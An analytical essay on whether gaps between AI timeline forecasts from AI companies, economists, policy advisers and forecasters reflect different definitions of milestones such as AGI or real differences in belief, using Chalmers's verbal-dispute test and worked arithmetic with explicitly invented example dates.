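# Whether disagreement between communities about AI timelines is definitional or substantive

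## What event does each community have in mind when it gives a date?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a milestone, which may be a stated level of ability or a stated effect on the world. AI companies, economists, government advisers and professional forecasters all publish timelines, and their dates range from "it has already happened" to the twenty-second century. The milestone named most often is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive work. Definitions of AGI vary widely, and some communities avoid the term. So two people who give different dates may expect different futures, or they may expect much the same future but be dating different events in it.

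In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI within two to three years, or roughly 2028 to 2029, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. A month earlier, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) had answered the question in their title, *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, with "Probably not". They think annual growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4 to 5% is a much more reasonable baseline. Hassabis seems to expect a revolution this decade, while the economists seem to rule one out until about 2040.

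The two dates don't yet amount to a disagreement, because Hassabis is talking about a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, while Moll and Imas are talking about economic growth as measured in the national accounts. Moll and Imas describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and think the explosion in capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening, but they doubt it will produce double-digit growth so soon. Hassabis could have his system in 2029, the economy could grow by 4% that year, and nobody would have been wrong. Moll and Imas also say that they are "not making a forecast", though they have bet money on a related claim. This doesn't mean they agree with Hassabis about AGI, for which they give no date.

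### What a date leaves out

A timeline is best given as a probability distribution, which gives, for each year, the chance that the milestone will have arrived by then. The single date in a headline is usually the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the chance reaches 50%. Forecasters with the same median can still disagree about the rest of the distribution. Suppose one forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2042. Another gives it 30% by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 65% by 2060. Both have a median of 2035, but the second thinks arrival by 2030 is three times as likely and leaves a 35% chance that the milestone arrives after 2060 or never.

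Survey medians pool the answers of many people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that AI researchers in 2023 put a 50% chance on one milestone by 2047. That date summarises the field, and few of the respondents may have had 2047 in mind.

Some statements that sound like timelines are conditional forecasts, which assume that something else happens first. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, offers one. Scaling laws are the observed regularities by which AI systems improve as developers use more computing power, and if these laws continue for "only a year or two longer", writes Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the AI he has in mind is likely to arrive. To get an ordinary timeline out of this, a reader has to add a probability that the laws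 do continue. With M for the milestone and S for continued scaling,

P(M) = P(M | S) × P(S) + P(M | not S) × P(not S).

If "likely" means 80% and a reader gives scaling a 70% chance of lasting, the first term is 56%. A reader who gives scaling a 30% chance gets 24%, without disputing Amodei's sentence.

If milestone B cannot happen unless milestone A has happened, then the chance of B by any given year is at most the chance of A by that year, and B's median date cannot be earlier than A's. Anybody who gives a later date for a stricter definition is therefore being consistent. This rule does not apply to Hassabis's AGI and Moll and Imas's 10% growth, since neither event strictly requires the other. Connecting those two requires a theory of how AI affects an economy.

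Finally, some forecasts have resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether and when an event has happened. Moll's bet, as described in EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), is about whether real GDP per person in the United States will rise by at least 15% in one year, measured from its prior peak, before the end of 2033. This measure adjusts for inflation and population growth, and it starts from the prior peak presumably so that the optimist can't win because of a rebound from a deep slump. In 2034 both sides will be able to look up who won. Hassabis's "full range of human cognitive abilities" has no such criteria, so two honest people in 2029 could examine the same system and disagree about whether he had been right.

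### Capability, deployment, transformation

Sarma and colleagues sort milestones into stages, which is useful for interpreting timelines. Capability is reached when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment is reached when that ability has become part of widely used products or workflows, before broad effects on society appear. Transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics at a significant scale.

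The stages can be far apart. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Sarma and colleagues cite that history but warn against relying on it, since software spreads through the cloud almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. They illustrate the resulting confusion with a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, who may both be correct.

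The scheme has two weaknesses when applied to real forecasts. First, outsiders may not know that the capability stage has been reached if a laboratory has not released the first system to qualify. Second, "transformation" covers an enormous range. A rise in growth from 2% to 3% would be measurable and important to economists, but nothing like the industrial revolution. Two people can therefore both forecast the transformation stage and mean events that differ in size by an order of magnitude.

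### AI companies

OpenAI's charter gives the best-known company definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This excludes tools that need a person at each step and systems that only match human performance. The definition isn't limited to desk work, so read literally it also covers surgery and plumbing. Sarma and colleagues point out that it leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make up "most".

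The wording also changes when others borrow it. Sarma and colleagues credit OpenAI with a definition on which systems do most economically valuable work "at or above" human level. This version allows systems to merely match humans, and it omits OpenAI's requirement that they be autonomous. RAND Europe (2025), writing with the Centre for Future Generations, describes systems that "match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work", which excludes physical work such as plumbing. A system could therefore count as AGI under RAND Europe's definition well before it did under OpenAI's.

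OpenAI itself has described AGI in different ways. A copy of its "About" page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, as saying in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles Altman published in 2026 give AGI less prominence than the 2018 charter did.

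In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats a definition of "powerful AI" from an earlier essay. The first property it lists is that the system is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. Amodei also calls it "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which implies many such systems. Kanchwala mentions that at Davos in January 2025 Amodei spoke instead of AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks". That description requires less ability than a Nobel Prize winner's but across a wider range of tasks, and it isn't obvious which standard a laboratory would meet first.

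Hassabis requires a system to have the full range of human cognitive abilities, not just strong scores on narrow tests. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Almost no human could pass, so his standard includes rare achievements as well as everyday ones.

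Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, distinguishes two levels of AGI. In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, Legg defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the mental tasks one would expect of an ordinary person. (Legg gave nearly the same definition in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast.) "Full AGI" covers everything human minds can achieve, including new physics and great symphonies. Legg places artificial superintelligence beyond full AGI but admits to having no good definition of it.

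Legg also describes a test for minimal AGI that comes closer to resolution criteria than anything else the company leaders offer. The system first attempts perhaps thousands of cognitive tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure disqualifies it. If it passes, a team with full access to its internals gets a month or two to look for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. If the team finds none, Legg would call the system AGI for most practical purposes.

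Hassabis's AGI looks a lot like Legg's full AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. The two DeepMind co-founders can therefore use "AGI" for events that Legg expects to be several years apart.

Other leaders have given no definition. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man specified a definition, test or threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. A few weeks later, Hassabis still put AGI two to three years away. These statements don't show whether Brockman rates Astra's abilities more highly than Hassabis does,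 or whether the two agree on what it can do and differ only on what counts as AGI.

The history of the term explains some of this. Legg recalls suggesting "artificial general intelligence" to a colleague who needed a name for a field of study, the old project of building machines that can do many different things. People online then began to ask when AGI would arrive, treating it as a thing to be built rather than a field, without specifying what would count as AGI. It later emerged that a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security had already used the phrase and defined it by the cognitive work people do in industry and similar places. Legg says that people with distant timelines often turn out to be using a different definition, and that in some cases he agrees with them about what is going to happen. This is his impression of his own conversations, so it shows that such cases exist but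 not how common they are.

### Economists

Economists mostly forecast quantities that statistical agencies already publish, usually GDP growth, labour productivity, total factor productivity or employment. GDP growth is the yearly rise in an economy's total output, and labour productivity is output per worker or per hour. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, and economists commonly read its growth as technical progress.

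The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two influential 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both forecast AI's effect on total factor productivity, which doesn't require a definition of AGI. They use the same formula but reach very different conclusions because they put different inputs into it. Their forecasts differ even though the milestone is the same, which is the reverse of the situation with Hassabis and the growth sceptics.

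Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how they expected AI to affect their own firms over three years. On average, the executives predicted 1.4% higher productivity, 0.8% higher output and 0.7% lower employment. Employees predicted a 0.5% rise in employment at their firms. The forecasters were business people, but economists chose the questions. These covered productivity, output and headcount over a short horizon, and did not require anyone to imagine an AI as capable as a Nobel Prize winner.

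Economists show the same habits when they describe the present. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) examine data centre investment, adoption, prices, jobs and productivity. They find that investment has climbed sharply, while the effects on the labour market and aggregate productivity so far appear small.

General macroeconomic forecasts can include AI as an item of spending. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists surveyed at the end of November 2026 by the *Financial Times* and Chicago's Booth School expect continued growth and most often place the next recession in 2029 or later. They think its most likely cause is a collapse in AI-related spending. The median forecast in the November Survey of Professional Forecasters, summarised in Chinn's *November Survey of Professional Forecasters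 on GDP Growth* (2026), also has the economy growing, with a low probability of shrinking. The economists' "2029 or later" is a date for a recession, so it has almost nothing in common with Hassabis's 2028 or 2029.

Longer-range surveys use looser questions. The *Financial Times* asked 94 economists in Asia, the United States and Europe about the next ten years, and 54% expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to see significant gains in growth and productivity from AI. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the survey, points out that the 54% is a share of respondents and doesn't measure how large the gains will be. "Significant" might mean half a percentage point a year to one economist and three to another.

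Transformative AI, at the far end, is defined by the size of its effect on the world. Sarma and colleagues trace the term to Holden Karnofsky, who was writing in 2016 for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and meant AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often translate this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour. The definition came from philanthropy rather than economics, and the forecasting models that developed it further also came largely from Open Philanthropy.

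Moll and Imas suggest converting growth rates into levels to make them easier to grasp. Over 15 years, an economy doubles at 4.7% annual growth and expands tenfold at 16.6%. They put growth today at about 2%, so a tenfold acceleration would mean 20% a year, which would multiply output by more than fifteen over the same period. Moll and Imas call even 10% extremely unlikely over that period, so they also reject the prospect of transformative AI when it is defined by growth. Their view doesn't rule out transformative AI defined by cognitive labour, because a country could automate a lot of office work and still grow at 5%. Whether they count as believers in transformative AI therefore depends on which definition is used.

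### Policymakers and their advisers

The event officials care about depends on the decision they have to make. For much of the security world, it is a shift in military or economic power. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants, chaired by a simulated National Security Advisor, respond to a scenario that is both an acute crisis for American national or economic security and a signpost on the way to a transformative future. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should give priority to avoiding strategic disaster on the path to AGI, whatever course that path takes, and they worry about adversaries' AI-enabled military capabilities along the way. An official who thinks like this may care much less about the year a system passes Legg's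 test than about the year a rival gains a usable advantage.

That event does not fit neatly into the three stages. Sarma and colleagues list national security and geopolitics under transformation, the last stage, but they also say that dangerous capabilities can be consequential before widespread deployment and may arrive before AGI under any definition. For example, a government could have a powerful cyberweapon in a single building without the widespread deployment of the middle stage.

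Other policy writers borrow a capability definition and ask strategic questions about the systems it describes. RAND Europe's definition, quoted above, is about cognitive work, and RAND Europe then asks how soon such systems might emerge, how they could reshape geopolitics and whether Europe is prepared. Company leaders also discuss AI in strategic terms when they address governments. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports Amodei's warning that powerful AI may be the most serious national security threat in a century.

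These writers all advise or lobby governments, and the officials who read them may have a different event in mind. The definition clearly affects policy recommendations. Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames held in 2024, participants' recommendations "varied dramatically" with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that a regulation fitting every definition of AGI is "simply impossible".

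A few frameworks avoid the problem by defining a threshold in inputs, such as the amount of computation used in training. Regulators can observe and administer such a threshold more easily than they can measure general intelligence. Sarma and colleagues regard it as a crude supplement, since the same input can yield different capabilities and developers can game the threshold.

### Forecasters and survey designers

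Professional and amateur forecasters want questions whose answers can eventually be checked. On platforms such as Metaculus, where many people submit probabilities, each question has its own resolution criteria, and those for AGI are easier to meet than many common definitions of it.

Academic surveys use written definitions, and two of them come up in nearly every discussion of timelines. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked about the full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave a far later date for full automation, even though the two definitions sound nearly equivalent.

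Both survey terms, HLMI and full automation of labour, have been misreported. In an earlier survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used HLMI for machines able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". Grace and colleagues later used it for machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so a date for one definition does not apply to the other. An otherwise careful review by Sarma and colleagues quotes the earlier wording when reporting answers that Grace and colleagues collected under the stricter one, although the review's own summary gives the stricter version correctly. The review also describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, but the survey question is about what machines *could* do, whether or not any employer has bought them. Both milestones belong to the capability stage.

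Forecasters also use other targets. Some models predict when AI will match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is called Top human-Expert Dominating AI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has asked experts about both capability and transformation. Its capability question was whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Its transformation question was how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies, and the median expert chose a "technology of the century". Forecasters share a way of writing questions down, but the questions can be about any stage.

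### Do companies mean capability and economists mean transformation?

Sarma and colleagues give the usual summary, which is that computer scientists and AI researchers typically forecast when a capability will exist, while economists typically forecast economic transformation. This is a good first guess about an unfamiliar forecast. It holds for Hassabis and Legg among the AI researchers, and for Moll and Imas among the economists.

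OpenAI's charter can be read as describing a capability, even though it defines AGI by economically valuable work. On this reading, AI systems have to be better than humans at most of that work, but no firm has to be using them and GDP need not have changed. Someone could also reasonably hold that a system has not outperformed humans at most valuable work until it has done so in actual jobs, and that person would wait for deployment before calling it AGI.

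The more serious problem is that people at AI companies forecast growth too. Moll and Imas quote Amodei as saying that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15% a year, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas as advising people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. These are claims about transformation in the units economists use. Amodei's 10 to 15% and the economists' 4 to 5% are figures for the same quantity, so the gap between them can't be explained by saying that the two communities have different events in mind.

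The other half of the summary has a different problem. Many economists who forecast growth are not forecasting AGI, or transformation in any strong sense. An executive who expects 1.4% more productivity in three years is describing an ordinary good investment. Comparing that forecast with Hassabis's date of 2028 or 2029 does not show that the executive is sceptical about AGI, because the executive may never have formed an opinion about it.

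So a forecaster's actual words are a better guide to which event they mean than their profession is. The table lists the main targets and the stage each belongs to on a literal reading of its wording.

| Community | Target | Stage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Capability, on an economic yardstick | Charter of OpenAI |
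| AI companies | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Capability | Amodei: likely if scaling laws last a year or two longer |
| AI companies | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Capability | Hassabis, in Kanchwala: two to three years from October 2026 |
| AI companies | "Minimal AGI", the cognitive things people can typically do | Capability | Legg, in The Decoder: 50% by 2028 |
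| Economists | Annual GDP growth | Transformation | Moll and Imas: above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years |
| Economists | Productivity, output and jobs at firms | Transformation, at its mildest | Yotzov and colleagues: executives expect 1.4% more productivity in three years |
| Policy advisers | A crisis or shift in national or economic security | Any stage | Exercises run by Predd and colleagues |
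| Policy advisers | Systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work | Capability | Definition used by RAND Europe |
| Forecasters | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Capability | 2023 survey of AI researchers, in Sarma and colleagues: 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasters | Full automation of labour: every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | Capability | Same survey, with a far later median |
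| Forecasters | Transformative AI, often as a tenfold acceleration of growth | Transformation | Karnofsky's definition, in Sarma and colleagues |
| Parties to a bet | A one-year rise of 15% in US real GDP per person, from the prior peak | Transformation | Terms in EconoTimes: by the end of 2033 |

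## How can a difference in meaning be told apart from a difference in belief?

Two people who give dates for different events may also disagree about each event. Hassabis gives a date for a machine, while Moll and Imas write about growth, but they might still disagree if all three were asked about the machine, or all three about growth. Philosophers have a test for whether a disagreement remains once people agree on the wording. The remaining disagreement can be measured in years by simple subtraction, but the result is easy to misread.

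### Chalmers's test

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), borrows an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing from the north of it to the east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Everybody agrees about where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so they have nothing left to argue about once they separate the two meanings.

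Chalmers defines a dispute over a sentence as verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression in the sentence means. Whether a dispute is verbal therefore depends on the people as well as the sentence. Two engineers could have a verbal dispute over "AGI will arrive by 2030" while two economists have a substantive one over the same sentence.

Chalmers proposes a "method of elimination" that doesn't rely on definitions, since people often can't define the words they use. The parties stop using the disputed word, then look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly substantive; otherwise, it was almost certainly about what the word means.

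People who disagree over whether O.J. Simpson was a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and will still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. Those who disagree over whether Pluto is a planet will struggle to find a comparable disagreement once they give up the word "planet".

If two people stop using a disputed term and still disagree about some sentence, that sentence has to bear on the one they originally disputed. Chalmers's rough criterion is that if they came to agree that the remaining sentence was true, they would (if reasonable) agree that the original was true, and likewise if false. If two forecasters stop using "AGI" and find that they disagree about interest rates, that may not be what they were arguing about.

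Many disputes are partly verbal, mixing a difference in meaning with a difference in belief. Chalmers also describes verbal agreement, where people accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently. Two people who both say "AGI by 2030" may be doing this, and they are less likely to notice it than two people who disagree.

Many AI forecasters know a similar exercise from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "Taboo Your Words". Yudkowsky adds that people should describe what they would observe rather than invent a new word to replace the old one. Replacing "AGI" with "human-level AI" therefore achieves very little. If the restated claim contains another doubtful word, Chalmers would have the parties ban that word too and repeat the exercise.

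The method fails when a language has no other words for stating the disagreement. If a language had only one moral word, "good", banning it would leave its speakers unable to express a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English, and AGI is unlikely to be one of them, because people have plenty of other words for tasks, jobs and output. The method also doesn't settle which meaning a word ought to have, which can matter a great deal when a contract or a law contains it.

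### An exchange about AGI

In late 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both at enough length to run the test.

In Chalmers's version for arguments of the form "What is X?", each side's meaning gets its own numbered label. Let general-1 mean "good at every kind of task, without specialising". LeCun argues that people aren't general-1, and cites chess, which they play poorly because they can't hold enough possible continuations in memory. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree and that even Magnus Carlsen may not play optimally, so he doesn't think people are general-1 either.

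Here, "general-2" means "able in theory to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data". Hassabis believes that human brains and AI foundation models are approximately general-2. LeCun's point about chess concerns what people can do with the memory they have, so it doesn't contradict this. Their statements therefore show no remaining disagreement on the question they were arguing about. Hassabis made a similar diagnosis when he accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

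However, another claim LeCun made in that interview passes the test. He called people who expect AGI in a year or two "completely delusional", and said that feeding the world to language models as tokens would not produce it. Without the term AGI, the claim might be that no AI system will match people across the range of cognitive work by the end of 2027. That is a prediction about the world, so someone who expected such a system in 2027 would have a substantive disagreement with LeCun.

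It isn't clear that Hassabis is that person. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that he and LeCun had each argued at Davos that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it. His October estimate of two to three years points to late 2028 or 2029, after the period LeCun was describing, so both statements could be correct. Given LeCun's tone, the two men probably do disagree about 2029, but establishing this would require a probability from each of them for the same system by the same year.

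Claims that AGI is already here are harder to test when the speaker, like Huang and Brockman, doesn't explain in other words what "AGI" means. AGI Society tried to do this for GPT-6 Astra using published tests. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal, the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived could accept both scores.

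Other people give reasons that can be restated without the term "AGI". Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), that "We got AGI when we started to have language", because a model with language can attempt an open-ended set of tasks. Ben Goertzel, an early champion of the term, told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself and lacks a creative spark. The two may well agree that early language models would attempt almost anything and did much of it badly. Whether they agree about Astra depends on what "creative spark" means, so they would next have to describe Astra without using that phrase.

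### The arithmetic

Elimination can show that a disagreement exists, but not how many years of a gap it accounts for. For that, suppose group A has published a date for milestone 1 and group B has published a date for milestone 2. Write A1 and A2 for the years that group A would give for the two milestones, and B1 and B2 for group B's. The headline gap is B2 − A1, and it splits like this:

B2 − A1 = (A2 − A1) + (B2 − A2).

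The first bracket is the interval group A expects between the milestones. It is a target difference, because the people are the same and only the event has changed. The second bracket is a belief difference, because both groups are dating milestone 2.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose company staff forecast when AI will reach a certain capability, economists forecast when it will transform the economy, and each group also gives an interviewer a date for the other's milestone.

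| Invented example | Capability | Transformation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | 2029 | 2040 | 11 years |
| Economists | 2038 | 2060 | 22 years |
| Difference between the groups | 9 years | 20 years | 11 years |

The newspapers would report 2029 against 2060, a gap of 31 years. By the formula above, 11 of those years are target difference (2029 to 2040, both from company staff) and 20 are belief difference (2040 to 2060, both for transformation). But one could equally well start from the economists' end:

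B2 − A1 = (B2 − B1) + (B1 − A1).

In this order, the difference in target accounts for 22 years of the gap (2038 to 2060, both from economists) and the difference in belief accounts for 9 (2029 to 2038, both for capability). The gap now looks mostly definitional, though the same four dates make it look mostly substantive in the other order.

Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the groups disagree about the lag from capability to transformation, which company staff put at 11 years and economists at 22. The 31 years consist of three parts: 9 years of disagreement about when the capability will exist, 11 years of lag that both groups expect, and a further 11 that only the economists expect. The first order of subtraction counts the last part as a difference in belief, and the second counts it as a difference in target.

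The extra lag is a factual disagreement about how fast firms will reorganise around a new technology, and whether AI will spread as slowly as factory electrification did or as fast as software does. So it would be wrong to describe 22 of the 31 years as "just definitions". It is fair to say that the groups are 9 years apart on capability and 20 years apart on transformation, and to let the reader decide which event matters.

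Readers can't work out any of this from the two headline dates, which give only A1 and B2. Sarma and colleagues are right that a researcher's date of 2030 and an economist's date of 2045 may both be correct. But the researcher and the economist could also disagree sharply about either event and still give those same dates.

A more extreme invented case shows how much the order can matter. Both groups expect the capability in 2029, but company staff expect transformation in 2034 and economists expect it in 2060. The headline gap, between the staff's date for capability and the economists' date for transformation, is again 31 years. The groups differ by 26 years on transformation but agree exactly on capability, so a careless analyst who compared them only on capability could conclude that the whole dispute was semantic.

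The difference in meaning and the difference in belief can also cancel out, producing Chalmers's verbal agreement. For example, company staff might expect capability in 2035 and transformation in 2045, while economists expect them in 2025 and 2035. If company staff publish their capability date and economists publish their transformation date, both groups report 2035 even though they disagree by ten years on each milestone.

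Forecast dates are usually medians, and the interval between two medians can differ from the lag the forecaster expects. A forecaster might think three futures are equally likely. In one, capability comes in 2030 and transformation in 2031; in another, 2035 and 2065; in the last, 2060 and 2062. The median dates are 2035 for capability and 2062 for transformation, 27 years apart. But the lags are 1, 30 and 2 years, so the median lag is only 2 years. It is therefore better to ask a group about the lag directly than to infer it from the medians.

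### What else has to match

Forecasts are comparable only if they refer to the same milestone and were made at about the same time. In January 2026, Hassabis called AI systems "nowhere near" human level. Later that year he told Google's I/O conference that AGI was possible within five years, The Decoder reported, and by October he was talking about two to three. An economist's forecast from January and Hassabis's from October would differ partly because of what happened in between.

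Dates can also move later. When *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress, came out in April 2025, its authors Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for what they call strong AGI. By November their medians were 2030, 2035 and 2033, according to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk article they wrote with several of their critics. They attribute the shift to events and to improvements in their forecasting model. Lifland's median moved four years in seven months, and those four years are nearly half of the nine-year capability gap in the invented example.

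Even one person's forecasts may differ over time partly because the meaning of the target has changed. The research organisation Epoch AI, in a review of forecasts made up to about 2022, gives a median of 2052 for Ajeya Cotra's model of transformative AI and 2040 for her personal forecast two years later. One reason it lists for the change is that Cotra had lowered her estimate of what would count as transformative. Some of the 12-year difference may therefore come from a change in what she was forecasting.

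A forecaster may give a date on the assumption that the event will happen, or may allow for the chance that it never will. Epoch AI's figures for two models show how much this can matter. Cotra's model uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, and then estimates when someone could afford it. It gives a 78% chance of arrival by 2100. Tom Davidson's model treats past AI research as a run of failed trials and calculates the chance that a later trial succeeds. It gives only a 20% chance by 2100, so its median falls after that year, at least 48 years later than Cotra's.

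Now assume that the event does happen by 2100. The conditional probability for any earlier year t is

P(by t | by 2100) = P(by t) / P(by 2100),

so the conditional median is the year in which a model reaches half of its figure for 2100. Davidson's has to reach 10%, which it does in 2044. Cotra's has to reach 39%. It stands at 8% in 2030 and 47% in 2050, and a straight line between those points crosses 39% in about 2046. A gap of half a century has shrunk to roughly two years, with the sceptical model now slightly *earlier*.

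The models still disagree as much as before, but the disagreement is now in the 78% and the 20%, which a person who saw only the conditional dates would never learn about. It is safer to compare probabilities for a fixed year. By 2050 Cotra's model gives 47% and Davidson's 11%, a gap of 36 percentage points, and the subtraction from the invented example works on percentages just as it does on dates. (Epoch AI interpolated some of its figures, and warns that its sources don't all define the event in the same way, so even this comparison is rough.)

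Finally, the dates have to be the same kind of number. A forecaster could in good faith quote the mode, the single most likely year, instead of the median. Timelines tend to have a long tail of late dates, so the mode is usually earlier than the median.

A scenario's date may differ from a forecast without reflecting a difference in meaning or belief. The *AI 2027* team considered strong AGI in 2027 plausible but faster than their medians. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Reading the title as the team's forecast therefore mistakes one author's earlier median for the current median of the whole team.

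Hassabis's remark that something is "possible within five years" is compatible with a probability of 15% or of 85%. Converting the remark into a median means guessing, so it makes little sense to calculate the difference between it and an economist's median.

### Two study designs

Groups seldom volunteer the dates this subtraction needs, so somebody has to ask for them. One way is to ask the same people about different milestones. This holds their beliefs about AI fixed, so the interval between their answers measures the target difference. But respondents may not treat the two questions independently, since someone who has just written 2040 for one milestone may feel obliged to write a later date for the next. Researchers can avoid this by giving each question to a different random part of one sample, as the 2023 survey of AI researchers did with HLMI and full automation of labour. The two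 parts should hold much the same beliefs on average, so the interval between their answers still measures the target difference.

The other way is to ask different groups about the same milestone, as LEAP does with its panels of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Because the wording is fixed, the gap between the groups' forecasts measures their difference in belief, provided they all take the milestone to mean the same event.

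In the invented example, a study that used only the first design, on company staff, would find the 11-year interval but nothing about the economists. A study that used only the second, on capability, would find the 9-year gap but miss the disagreement about the lag. To get all four dates, researchers must ask both groups about both milestones in the same month. If a survey also asks for growth forecasts under a stated level of AI progress, researchers can split the variance in economists' forecasts between differences in the AI progress they expect and differences in the effect they think it will have.

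## How far do dates move when the same people are asked about different milestones?

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, emailed every researcher it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. It had 18,459 working addresses, offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work, and received 2,778 responses (15%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of the questions. It received usable answers about HLMI from 1,714 people and about full automation of labour from 774.

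The HLMI group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047, and the full automation group's reached it 69 years later, in 2116. AI Impacts had also asked about both milestones in 2016 and 2022, and found a gap each time.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 10% chance | Full automation, 50% chance | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
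| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the forecast dates moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for full automation. The HLMI shift is large for little more than a year, but it is less than a fifth of the gap between the dates given for the two milestones. The change in venues, from two in 2022 to six in 2023, doesn't explain the shift, because in 2023 respondents from the original two venues differed from the rest by about a quarter of a year on HLMI and about six years on full automation.

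The gap also depends on which probability is compared. In 2023, the dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart, 2027 and 2037. For someone concerned mainly with early arrival, the choice of milestone matters much less than the medians suggest.

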